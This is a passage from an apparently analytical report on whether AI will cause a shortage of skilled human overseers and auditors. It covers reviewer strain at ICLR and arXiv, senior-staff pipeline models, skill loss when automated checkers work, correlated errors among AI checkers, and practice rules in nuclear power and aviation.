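Medical residencies combine several of these ideas. New doctors examine patients and propose treatments under supervision, and senior doctors give them more independence as they improve. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, helps pay hospitals for the teaching. Brookings suggests that junior lawyers and consultants could learn the same way, by shadowing negotiations and gradually taking the lead. In a residency for AI oversight, trainees could investigate cases before seeing the AI's answer, then discuss the differences with an experienced reviewer.

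Zhang proposes that universities run short residencies. Companies would pay for the routine work the trainees did, and the trainees would pay tuition, which they could finance with student loans. Minimum wage laws would not block this arrangement, because tuition is not a wage. Universities could also certify what the trainees had learned. But if AI can do the routine work, that work might soon be worth almost nothing, and tuition would then have to cover nearly the full cost of the residencies.

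Governments can also pay for too little training. In 1997, Congress capped the number of residency places that Medicare supports, and it has added few since. Brookings argues that taxpayers should not fund white-collar training the way they fund doctors' training. The case for public money is stronger for people who check AI in hospitals, banks or power grids, because much of the harm from a missed error would fall on people outside the company.

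Medicine in the United States also requires residency training for a full licence, so hospitals cannot avoid the cost by hiring doctors who skipped it. Most office work has no such rule. A security company, for example, can hire anyone it likes, so voluntary residencies would face the same poaching problem as any other training unless regulators required supervised practice for the people who sign off on high-risk AI systems.

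## How soon would a shortage of overseers appear?

A shortage of overseers can appear immediately if AI produces more output than existing staff can check, and academic publishing already shows signs of this. A shortage caused by hiring fewer beginners would come later, in about 2028 at the earliest and more likely in the 2030s. Forecasters disagree about whether AI will still need human overseers by then.

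### More output, same number of checkers

Gan, whose work distinguishes execution from evaluation, models the two effects separately. When AI makes execution cheap, people produce more drafts, programs and reports, but the number of people who can judge them stays the same at first. The share of output that gets checked is then

share checked = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *V* ÷ (*κ* × *G*)

up to a maximum of 1. *G* is the number of outputs and *m* is the share of the checking that a machine can do. *V* is the human time available for checking, and *κ* is the average human time that each output needs.

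In Gan's example, a machine can do a fifth of the checking and people have time for half of the rest. Suppose a company produces 100 reports a week. A program checks 20 of them, and the staff have time for 40 of the other 80, so the company checks 60 percent. If AI doubles the number of reports to 200, the program checks 40 and the staff still check 40, so the share falls to 40 percent. The company now checks 80 reports instead of 60, but the number left unchecked has tripled from 40 to 120. To get back to 60 percent, it would need twice as many reviewers or a program that could check 80 reports.

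The formula counts checks rather than errors. Reviewers who start with the riskiest reports may catch most of the serious mistakes even when they read fewer than half of all reports. The formula also does not assume that AI's work is worse than a person's.

Formal proofs avoid this problem because mathematicians write them in a language so precise that a program such as Lean can check every step. With *m* equal to 1, the human part of the formula disappears, and the share checked stays at 100 percent however many proofs AI produces. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended, but this takes no longer for a proof of 10,000 lines than for one of ten. Most oversight work, such as reviewing a dismissed security alert, has no equivalent checker.

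### Reviewers under pressure

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference, publishes its reviews, so Gan could count both the papers and the reviews. The conference reviewed 1,565 submissions in 2019 and 19,474 in 2026. The number of reviews grew even faster, from 4,764 to 75,859, and each paper has received about four reviews since 2021.

Since 2025, ICLR has required every submission to have an author who is registered to review, which has helped it keep up with the number of submissions. A bank or hospital that uses AI to produce more work has no similar supply of reviewers.

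The reviews show small signs of strain. Their average length fell from 507 words in 2022 to 439 in 2026, though that is still longer than in 2019. Reviewers' average confidence in their own judgment fell from 3.77 to 3.62 on a five-point scale, but most of that drop had happened by 2023. Gan does not attribute these changes to AI, because the conference was already growing quickly and also changed its rules.

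Checking can also be poor even when the number of reviews stays stable. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* cites a field report that examined 300 ICLR submissions from 2026 and found made-up references in at least 50. Three to five expert reviewers had read each of these papers and missed them. A program can do much of the work of looking up references, so a lack of experts wasn't the only cause.

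Gan's comparison of two kinds of paper points to the same problem. About 12 percent of ICLR submissions rest on mathematical proofs, which a reader has to judge, and about 52 percent rest on benchmark results, which someone could in principle check by rerunning the code. If machine checking protected the benchmark papers, their review scores should have remained a better guide to how often other researchers later cited them. Instead, the correlation between scores and citations fell by about the same amount for both kinds, from roughly 0.55 to 0.38. Some of that fall may only reflect how little time recent papers have had to collect citations. The lack of a difference makes sense because machine-checkable work escapes the pressure only if someone runs the check, and ICLR's reviewers read both kinds of paper without rerunning the code.

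ArXiv, the largest server for preprints (papers posted before peer review), tried to reduce how much its volunteer moderators had to check. The moderators decide whether submissions meet basic scholarly standards. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) reports that monthly submissions rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

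On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each author to two new papers a month and three active submissions at a time. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, said a fairly small proportion of authors were taking up much of the moderators' time with poor papers, which could delay good ones by days or weeks (Gault, 2026). The cap doesn't limit total submissions, which rose again in October to a record 42,152 (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026). One month of data is too little to judge the policy, and the total might have risen more without it. ArXiv calls the cap a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools.

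The same thing can happen in security work. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* also describes cURL, a free program for transferring data, whose maintainers invite outsiders to report security flaws. In 2025, AI wrote about a fifth of the reports, and only about one report in 20 described a real flaw. The lead maintainer considered ending cash rewards for reports. In law, by contrast, courts have punished lawyers for citing cases that AI invented, and the paper argues that lawyers keep checking AI-written briefs because they face worse consequences if they don't. The amount of checking therefore depends on the penalties for missing an error as well as on the number of experts.

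### Fewer beginners, then fewer seniors

Gan describes the second effect, a delayed fall in the number of senior staff, with a simple equation:

seniors next year = (1 − *δ*) × seniors this year + *μ* × beginners who entered *L* years ago

Here *δ* is the share of seniors who leave each year, *μ* is the share of beginners who eventually become senior, and *L* is the number of years that takes.

Suppose a profession has 1,000 senior evaluators, 3.3 percent of them leave each year, and beginners take ten years to become senior. If the profession is stable, 33 senior evaluators leave each year and 33 people replace them. Now suppose 19 percent fewer beginners enter, a figure taken from the employment gap for young workers in the payroll records. The number of senior evaluators stays the same for ten years, because the people becoming senior entered before the drop. After that, only about 27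 people a year replace the 33 who leave.

The table shows the result, along with an extreme case in which no beginners enter at all.

| Years since entry fell | Seniors if 19% fewer beginners enter | Seniors if no beginners enter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 15 | 971 | 846 |
| 20 | 946 | 715 |
| 30 | 907 | 511 |
| 40 | 879 | 365 |
| Eventually | 810 | 0 |

Twenty years after entry falls by 19 percent, the profession has about 5 percent fewer seniors. The loss eventually reaches 19 percent, but it takes about 31 years to reach half of that. A 19 percent drop in entry is also a high assumption. If entry fell by 11 percent, as young workers' employment in the exposed occupations did, the profession would have only 3 percent fewer seniors after twenty years.

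Gan chose the 3.3 percent exit rate as an illustration and did not measure it. That rate implies that people spend about 30 years in senior work, which is far too long for many oversight jobs. If a tenth of the seniors left each year, as on the support desk described earlier, the loss after twenty years would be 12 percent instead of 5 percent.

The timing depends mostly on how long people take to become senior. In Gan's scenarios, which count from 2022, the number of seniors would start to fall in 2028 if this takes six years, in 2032 if it takes ten and in 2037 if it takes fifteen. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) estimates that a junior software developer whose learning suffered in 2025 would reach senior work between 2030 and 2035.

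The delay also makes the loss slow to reverse. If employers noticed the first missing seniors in year ten and immediately hired as many beginners as they used to, the number of seniors would still fall for another ten years, because the smaller groups of beginners already hired would still be moving into senior roles. Half of the gap would remain two decades after that.

Employers could respond in other ways, though. In the example, they could make up for 19 percent fewer beginners by raising the share who become senior from, say, 40 to 49 percent. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that firms that adopted AI have already promoted slightly more of their juniors. Employers could also keep older staff for longer or shorten the training. Besides simulated practice, Catalini and colleagues propose keeping records of how good each person's past judgments were, which would help employers recognise sooner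 who is ready for senior work.

### Beginners who learn less

The number of beginners matters, but AI may also change how much each one learns. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) assumes that beginners become senior only by practising unaided on work that AI cannot yet do. Its "pipeline index" multiplies the number of beginners by the share of their work that they do unaided and by the share of the work that AI does not cover.

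Three moderate declines can combine into a large one. If the number of juniors falls by 19 percent, they do half of their work unaided, and AI covers 40 percent of the tasks, the index falls to 0.81 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 24 percent of its level before AI. With so few new seniors, the profession in the earlier example would have more than a fifth fewer seniors after twenty years, rather than 5 percent fewer. In this model, the only remedy is for firms to have juniors do some of the difficult work without AI, even though they will do it less well than seniors would.

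The model is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes beginners learn nothing while using AI, and some programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment did learn. But it shows why counting people could miss most of a shortage.

Gan makes separate predictions about the number of seniors and their skill. Total capacity to evaluate is the number of seniors multiplied by their average skill, so a 5 percent fall in numbers and a 10 percent fall in skill would together reduce it by 14.5 percent. Almost any theory predicts fewer seniors some years after fewer beginners enter, but only a theory in which people learn to evaluate by doing the work predicts that each senior will also be less skilled. To test the prediction about skill, researchers would have to measure how well mid-career people find errors, not just count them.

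### What the employment data show so far

To see whether AI was already affecting execution more than evaluation, Gan needed to know how much of each every occupation involved. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored all 19,265 task descriptions in the 2021 edition of the O*NET database from 0 for pure evaluation to 100 for pure execution. It scored each task without being given the occupation it came from. Entering patients' details into a record system scores 95, and inspecting welds against a specification scores 12. Complex heart surgery scores 90, because the scale doesn't measure how routine a task is.

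Gan then averaged the scores for each occupation. White-collar occupations average 62. Accountants and auditors score 43, insurance underwriters 30 and mathematicians 73.

To check Claude's scores, four people independently scored a random sample of 200 tasks. Their scores differed by 24 points on average, so there is no obviously correct score for many tasks. Claude's scores still had a correlation of 0.81 with the average of the four. They also predicted the average of any three people better than the fourth person's scores did.

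White-collar occupations that involve more evaluation have grown faster, and were already doing so before generative AI, although we would also expect this pattern if AI were replacing execution. The table shows how much more slowly employment grew in occupations with an execution score one standard deviation higher.

| Period | Slower growth per year |
|---|---|
| 2016–2019 | 1.35% |
| 2019–2022 | 0.69% |
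| 2022–2025 | 1.05% |

A similar pattern goes back to 2012. Gan found no break after 2022, but could have detected only a large one with the data available. Most of the difference is between broad families of occupations, such as health care and office support, and it nearly disappears within them. Growing demand for health care, education and management could therefore explain the difference without any role for AI.

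Gan also compared the same occupation across industries. If AI were responsible, jobs heavy in execution should have shrunk faster in industries that adopted AI early. The evidence for this was weak, and the comparison could not separate early use of AI from early use of other software.

Combining the execution scores with data on how people use Claude gives the strongest hint of an effect. Between 2022 and 2025, employment fell by an average of 4.6 percent in white-collar occupations above the median for both execution and Claude use. It grew by 3 to 7 percent in the other three combinations. However, the conversations with Claude date from the end of 2024 onwards, so Gan cannot tell whether AI use came before the job losses.

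Between 2019 and 2025, average pay rose faster in occupations with more execution than in those with more evaluation, the opposite of what we would expect if evaluators were already scarce. This comparison could be misleading if the lowest-paid workers in execution-heavy jobs were the first to leave, since that would raise average pay without anyone getting a raise.

Gan also looked for harm to beginners in a large government survey and found none. After 2022, people aged 22 to 30 in jobs heavy in execution did not become less likely to be employed than people aged 35 to 64. The survey was large enough to detect a change of about 0.8 percentage points. But it covers only people who are working or looking for work, and it classifies the unemployed by their last job. It would therefore miss graduates who never got a first job in the occupation, which matters because other studies explain the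 gap for young workers by slower hiring.

Nobody has tested the delayed effect, because Gan's data end in 2025 and, even with the shortest lag, the effect would not appear until 2028. To test it, researchers would need to record which tasks individual workers did as beginners and how well those workers evaluate other people's or AI's work years later.

### Would AI overtake the shortage?

Some forecasters expect AI to surpass human experts before a lack of beginners leads to a shortage of overseers. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to outperform the best human researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

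If they are right, the drop in hiring of beginners since 2022 hardly affects the supply of experienced people during the most important years. Nearly everyone who could oversee AI in 2027 already has the experience to do so, and a beginner hired today would not be ready in time. The immediate effect would matter much more, because AI advancing this quickly would also produce far more work to check. Employers would do better to keep their current experts in practice and choose carefully what they check.

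Even this forecast, a 35 to 65 percent chance that such AI will arrive before 2028, leaves substantial room for slower progress. Lifland and colleagues also want the industry to pause or slow AI development, and an international agreement to follow. If governments agreed on a long pause, people hired as beginners today might be senior by the time it ended.

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects automation to take longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Erdil sees about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and that his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance of such an explosion before 2029 above 50 percent.

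On Erdil's timeline, people who start work in 2026 could become senior in 2036 and oversee AI for several years, so it would matter whether employers train them. Yet by 2040 there would be only 4 to 5 percent fewer seniors, assuming that beginners take ten years to become senior and that there have been 19 percent fewer of them since 2022. Even if employers hired no beginners from 2027 onwards, there would be only about 12 percent fewer seniors.

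In the meantime, a doubling of output would do far more damage than the loss of beginners. In the example of the weekly reports, losing 5 percent of the staff's time means they check 38 reports instead of 40, while doubling the output adds 80 reports that need a human reader. The loss of beginners would matter more if it continued well past 2040 or if the remaining beginners learned much less. Erdil forecasts an even chance that full automation will not have arrived by 2040.

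Human overseers may also keep their jobs for some time after AI can replace them. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argues that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. Employers would have to reorganise their work around the new AI, and regulators might still require a person to approve important decisions.

Because the forecasts differ so much, it makes sense to compare the consequences of being wrong. If an industry trains beginners in 2027 and AI can do their jobs by 2030, the industry will have wasted a few years of wages and teaching. If it stops training them and finds in 2037 that it still needs people, the beginners it hires then will not be senior until about 2047. Each employer may still prefer to let its rivals pay for the training, especially if it expects AI to take over the work soon.

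## If AI does the checking, how much human skill is left when it fails?

An organisation with a very good automated checker may have hardly anyone left who can find errors without it. Gan and Gan predict this from a model that nobody has yet tested in a workplace. A second AI system could take over when the first fails, but AI systems tend to miss some of the same errors. Regulators in nuclear power and aviation already require regular practice, and reactor operators must also pass regular tests.

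### The case for a small human workforce

An automated checker can replace most human checkers without being perfect, as long as it finds more errors than the people an organisation would otherwise employ, at a lower cost. AI can also read every item, whereas people often have time only for a sample.

AI checking is already very cheap. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review proposed changes to Django, a popular tool for building websites. A review cost about 9 cents on average with Opus, the most expensive model, and about half a cent with Haiku, the cheapest.

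AI reviewers also check material that people don't. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Several praised the AI reviewers for reading a paper's computer code and finding problems that nobody could have seen from the manuscript alone.

AI models can even find flaws in their own work. *Broken by Default* (2026) took 89 AI-written programs with mathematically proven security flaws and asked the model that wrote each one to review it. The models recognised 70 as vulnerable. Because all 89 had flaws, the result doesn't show how often the models would flag safe programs as vulnerable.

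An organisation can also get through an outage by postponing a decision, suspending a service or switching to another company's AI. Gan and Gan accept that it may then need few or no human checkers in reserve.

In software, at least, AI reviewers are not yet good enough to support this case by themselves. Shen and colleagues chose 90 code changes that had passed a standard set of tests. Stricter tests and a manual check showed that 55 were wrong. Opus accepted 67 percent of the wrong changes at its lowest effort setting and 45 percent at high effort. The other two models accepted about half at high effort. Across all models and settings, the AI reviewers rejected only about 9 percent of correct changes.

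These were hard cases, because the standard tests had already missed the errors. By the researchers' count, about 17 percent of the Django changes that pass the standard tests fail the stricter ones. Out of 1,000 changes that pass the standard tests, Opus at high effort would therefore stop about 92 wrong ones and let 75 others through. The true result may be better, since for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the stricter tests may require something the original request did not. The study did not test human reviewers on the same changes, and its lead author works on a code review product.

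### Why a better checker can leave people less skilled

In Gan and Gan's model, people and the automated checker both supply evidence about whether an item contains an error. Imagine that a reviewer combines this evidence into a suspicion score for each item. Faulty items score higher on average, but some good items also get high scores. The gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is called *d*′ ("d-prime"). If reviewers accept false alarms on 5 percent of good items, then

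share of errors detected = Φ(*d*′ − 1.645)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x*. Independent sources of evidence add up once *d*′ is squared:

*d*′² = baseline + human skill + checker

At the baseline of 0.25, untrained people detect 12.6 percent of errors. Suppose the staff's skill adds 2.46 and the checker adds 6.25. The total is 8.96, so *d*′ is about 2.99, and the staff and the checker together detect 91.1 percent of errors. Without the checker, the total falls to 2.71 and the staff detect 50 percent.

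Because the evidence is added this way, a good checker makes extra human skill less useful while the checker works. The table shows the formula's results for staff whose skill rises from 2 to 3.

| Checker's contribution | Errors detected at skill 2 | Errors detected at skill 3 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no checker) | 44.2% | 56.3% | 12 points |
| 6.25 | 89.8% | 92.5% | 2.7 points |
| 16 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.1 points |

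Keeping people skilled takes training and practice, which cost money. An organisation that wants to minimise its total costs, including the harm from missed errors, adds training and practice only while they save more than they cost. With a better AI checker, it stops adding them sooner, so its staff get less practice.

Gan and Gan simulated three organisations that differ only in the quality of their checker. In the simulation, people lose 15 percent of their skill each period. The table shows the simulated results when the checker fails after working for a long time. Gan and Gan chose the inputs for illustration.

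| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | At the start of an outage | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

At the start of an outage, staff who had the best AI checker do only slightly better than untrained people. The organisation then starts to rebuild their skill, and after ten periods the gap between staff who had the best checker and those who had the weakest has narrowed to about 6 points.

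The managers in this simulation foresee the loss of skill, and their organisation bears all the harm from missed errors. They are right to prefer the best checker if they care only about average results. Over the long run, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15 percent for the one with the weakest. During outages, however, it misses 41.3 percent, compared with 23 percent for the other. The best checker is therefore a worse choice than the weakest only if errors during outages are much more harmful or more common than at other times. They could be more common if, for example, a software update both broke the checker and introduced new faults.

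An organisation that bears only part of the harm keeps even less skill. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears 30 percent of the harm detects 23 percent of errors at the start of an outage instead of 50 percent.

The simulated checkers are unavailable a fifth of the time, which few organisations would tolerate. Rarer outages would do less damage overall, but they would give managers less reason to keep people in practice.

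The length of outages matters as well as their frequency. If an AI checker fails for many short, unconnected periods, an organisation has the same reason to build human skill whether or not the checker is working today. If outages are rare but long, the organisation has little reason to build skill while the checker works, and a strong reason only once an outage has begun and already done some harm.

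### How much skill to hold in reserve

The simulated organisations can improve their staff's skill by the next period. If training takes longer, they have to start with more skill than they need at first. Gan and Gan give an example in which staff need a skill of 1 to meet a detection target, lose 10 percent of their skill each period, and get no benefit from new training until four periods after the outage begins. If they start at 1, their skill falls to 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 over the next three periods, so they miss the target three times before the training helps.

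To have 1 left in the fourth period, they must start with

1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.372

or 37 percent more than the target requires. The extra amount grows quickly with the length of training. If new training took ten periods to help, they would need to start with 2.58. These numbers measure skill, not staff, so an organisation could not necessarily meet the target by hiring 37 percent more people.

The reserve can be smaller if trainees are already due to qualify during the outage, or if checking by hand keeps the staff in practice. An organisation can also get by with less skill if it becomes more cautious. In the simulation, if the staff with the best checker accept false alarms on 20 percent of good items instead of 5 percent, they detect 50.6 percent of errors at the start of an outage instead of 21.5 percent, but they also hold up four times as many good items.

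A regulator could instead require enough skill to detect at least half of all errors during any outage. This would raise costs by about 15 percent for the organisation with the best checker, but not for the other two, which already keep enough skill. It would also remove the need to estimate how often rare outages will happen.

### When the model fails

A better checker can make human skill more valuable if only an expert can interpret its results. An organisation can test for this by measuring how much the checker increases *d*′² for skilled and unskilled reviewers. If the increase is larger for skilled reviewers, Gan and Gan's result may not apply.

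In the model, skill and the checker can also complement each other if the limit on false alarms is below about 2.3 percent. One weak piece of evidence then seldom justifies flagging an item, but two together may. With a 1 percent limit, one extra unit of skill raises detection by low-skilled reviewers from 5.3 to 13.5 percent without a checker, and from 13.5 to 22.8 percent with a weak one. The effect occurs only when reviewers detect fewer than half of the errors. Once the checker can detect at least half with only the baseline evidence, improving it further always reduces the incentive to maintain skill.

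The prediction also depends on what people do while the checker works. Gan and Gan's result applies to reviewers who work alongside the checker every day. If people only take over when the checker fails, as in the model by Singh and colleagues, a more accurate checker does not by itself make their skill less valuable.

Cheap, effective training would also prevent much of the loss of skill, and some skills may fade more slowly than the simulation assumes. To measure how quickly skills fade, Gan and Gan propose giving a checking tool to teams in random order and repeatedly testing them without it. They recommend randomising the training separately to see whether it can replace the lost practice.

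### When one AI checks another

An organisation could avoid many outages by keeping a second AI checker ready. It could also use the second checker every day to catch errors that the first one misses. How much this helps depends on how often each checker fails and how much their failures overlap. The share of errors that both miss is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares that each checker misses, and *ρ* is the correlation between their failures. Suppose each misses 10 percent of errors. If their failures are unrelated, only 1 percent of errors get past both. If the correlation is 0.3, 3.7 percent do. The second checker still catches most of what the first one misses, but far less than its separate accuracy would suggest.

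*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured this overlap by having 15 models with downloadable weights judge whether short claims were true. In the worst case, 37 percent of the claims that both models in a pair accepted were false, even after the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes.

Choosing models from different families helped only a little. When the researchers judged the models by their internal activity instead of their answers, pairs from different families had less correlated errors (0.26 instead of 0.36). But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and it rose slightly when the researchers read the activity another way.

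The formula helps explain why. In the example with two checkers, cutting the correlation from 0.3 to 0.2 reduces the share of errors that both miss from 3.7 to 2.8 percent. Replacing one checker with one that misses only 5 percent of errors, while leaving the correlation at 0.3, reduces that share to 2.5 percent. A more accurate second checker may therefore help more than one whose misses are less correlated with the first checker's.

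Adding many more AI checkers has a similar limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one statement followed from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine votes contained about as much information as

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent votes

All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. When they all gave the same answer, it was wrong 9 percent of the time. Nine models with the same average accuracy but independent errors would almost never agree on a wrong answer.

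Kohli treated the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer, and many of the questions were ambiguous, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that differ from most people's. The models, which included GPT-4o, are also well behind today's best. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and instructions to check product information and estimated that they were worth only 2.6 independent votes. Yet the panel did better than any of its members alone, so extra checkers can help even when their judgments overlap a lot.

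As AI models improve, the mistakes they still make may become more alike. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) describes an analysis by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models, in which larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors between language models and a different kind of AI judge, and the correlation persisted with each company's more advanced models.

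Song's own experiment is more encouraging. It used 30 pieces of AI-written work, including code and tutorials, with 150 planted errors in total. Two reviews by the model that had written the work found 42.7 percent of the errors. One review by that model and one by a leading model from another company found 56.7 percent. However, this was not significantly better than two reviews by the other company's model, so the improvement may have come from that model being a better reviewer, rather than from it being different from the model that wrote the work.

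Users often can't tell whether two AI products are independent. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) points out that public records rarely reveal which model a coding or reviewing product uses. Two products with different names may run on the same model and share most of its weaknesses.

Shared errors are also hard to find without someone who knows the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues partly solve this by asking each model about a claim and its opposite. If two models both answer that 61 is larger than 72 and also that it is smaller, both have certainly made a mistake. But if they consistently answer that it is larger, the test doesn't detect the error. Shared errors can therefore be hardest to detect in the most consistent models, which an organisation would probably prefer.

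People can be useful checkers even if they are less accurate than AI, provided they make different mistakes. In Kohli's main test, the same calculation gave 5.8 independent votes for human judges and 2.2 for the models. This comparison favours people, because other people's opinions defined the correct answers. People lose some of this independence if they depend on the same sources as the AI. Gan and Gan give the example of a reviewer and an AI model that rely on the same incorrect reference material.

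### Rules that require practice

If managers have too little reason to keep people in practice, regulators can require it. American nuclear power has some of the most detailed rules. As of August 2026, the federal regulations published on eCFR required a licensed operator at a power reactor to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. Operators who fell short had to work 40 hours under supervision before resuming their duties.

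Operators must also pass a practical test every year and a written exam in each round of training, which repeats at least every two years. They practise responses to a list of possible failures, many on a simulator that closely resembles their own plant's controls. Each year they practise for a loss of reactor coolant or electrical power, where the plant's design makes these relevant. Every two years they practise for less critical events, such as the failure of instruments or an automatic control system.

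Airline rules also require a minimum amount of practice. According to Gan and Gan, American airline pilots must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. This ensures some recent experience, but it is weak evidence that a pilot can recognise an automation failure, the kind of skill pilots in Casner's experiment struggled with.

For manual flying more generally, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, relied on advice. In 2013 it noted an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to include more manual flying in training and normal flights. Three years later, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots who used automation could still fly well by hand. The agency was also poorly placed to find out how often pilots flew manually.

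Gan and Gan suggest applying the main elements of the reactor rules to people who check AI: a minimum amount of unaided work, regular tests, and supervised practice for anyone who falls below the standard. The reactor minimum of seven 8-hour shifts is about a ninth of a full-time quarter. If a security company with 18 analysts adopted it, the equivalent of two analysts would be working without AI at any time. Their work would be slower but still useful, and beginners could also get practice from it.

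Some employers already require people to do some work without AI. Singh and colleagues mention workplaces where people must handle a minimum number of cases before they get access to AI, or commit to a judgment before they consult it. Shell requires early-career employees to define a problem themselves before using AI. Such rules may be hard to enforce, because many of Shen and Tamkin's participants used AI after agreeing not to.

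The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is revising its requirements for operators' licences, according to its presentation *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026). Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reports that the agency also completed separate rules for advanced reactors in March 2026.

The new rules, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, distinguish reactors that depend on their operators to limit the effects of an accident from reactors that can do so by design. Operators of the second kind of reactor get a different licence, but they still need training and exams, and must be able to shut the reactor down immediately. The same distinction could apply to AI. An organisation that can safely stop a service when its AI checker fails may need only a few people who can recognise the failure and stop the service, but a hospital that cannot stop treating patients needs people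 who can take over.

### Testing people without the checker

Hours of practice are only a rough guide to skill, so an organisation also has to test whether people can find planted errors while the AI checker is off. It must count false alarms too, because a reviewer could catch every error by rejecting everything.

Gan and Gan show how to convert the results into the units of their model. The formula is

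*d*′ = *z*(share of errors found) − *z*(share of good items rejected)

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. For a team that finds half of the errors and rejects 5 percent of good items, *d*′ is 0 − (−1.645), or 1.645. To find 90 percent with the same number of false alarms, the team would need a *d*′ of 2.93. In the units of the reserve calculation, this takes about 3.4 times as much skill.

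A useful test has to be fairly large. A test with 100 faulty items and 100 good ones can distinguish a team that finds half of the errors from one that finds 90 percent. But if the first team's skill fell by 15 percent, it would still find about 45 percent of the errors, and a single test of this size could not reliably detect the difference. To notice a gradual decline, an organisation must use more items, combine several people's results or wait longer between tests.

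Like simulations, planted errors cover only the kinds of failure that someone has thought of. This matters most if the checker fails because the work has changed. Examples from recent work make better test material than an old collection. Running the checker on those recent examples can also reveal that it has become less accurate while still appearing to work normally.

Regulators have to decide whether to require such tests. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) compares two ways to check whether a company meets the human oversight requirements of the EU's AI Act. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm that overseers are adequately trained, know the risk of trusting AI too much, and have a stop button. Or the auditor could watch them work with the system for a set time and record whether they notice errors and correct bad decisions.

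The checklist is cheaper and easier to apply to many companies, but it cannot show whether the overseers are good at finding errors. Even the practical test would miss a loss of unaided skill if an automated checker ran throughout. The simulated organisation with the best checker would do very well on such a test, because its staff detect 99.3 percent of errors until the checker fails.

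## Who will be able to audit AI systems?

There will probably be enough people to carry out the few technical audits that the law will soon require, provided that AI developers give them proper access. A shortage is more likely among doctors, lawyers, engineers and claims examiners who can tell when an AI system is wrong about their own field. Far more organisations need these experts, many of whom learn their trade by doing simple work that AI is taking over.

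### Domain auditors and technical auditors

Suppose a hospital uses AI to read chest X-rays. A radiologist reads 300 of the same images without seeing the AI's answers and finds that the AI misses small rib fractures. An engineer examines the training data and finds that nearly all the images came from one brand of X-ray machine, so the AI may do worse at hospitals that use another. These are two kinds of auditor, and neither could easily do the other's work. The radiologist is a domain auditor, who judges whether an AI system's output is right by the standards of a profession. The engineer is a technical auditor, who examines the model, its data and the company that developed it.

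Gaube and colleagues divide the work similarly in their example of an AI tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans. A senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, while a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as patients or equipment change. Both work for the hospital. They can still be independent of the AI's developers, but they may not want to find fault with a system their employer has bought.

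| | Domain auditor | Technical auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Examines | Diagnoses, contracts, insurance decisions, engineering designs | The model, its training data, its security, the developer's tests and procedures |
| Might discover | A missed fracture | Test questions that were also in the training data |
| Usual training | A professional degree or training on the job, then years of cases | A computing degree or research, then work in software, security or auditing |
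| Earlier jobs | Junior doctor, junior lawyer, claims examiner, design engineer | Developer, software tester, security analyst, information technology auditor |

The supply of domain auditors depends on how each profession trains its beginners. American doctors need some residency training for a full licence and a complete residency to become certified in a specialty, so hospitals will probably keep giving beginners supervised cases even if AI can handle the simple ones. American lawyers also need a licence, but most states don't require years of supervised practice to get one. Claims examiners learn largely on the job, and official forecasters expect their occupation to shrink.

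Technical auditors can come from several occupations, including security analysis, which forecasters expect to grow quickly, and network administration, which they expect to shrink. People can also learn to examine AI models as university researchers, without holding a mid-level job in a company.

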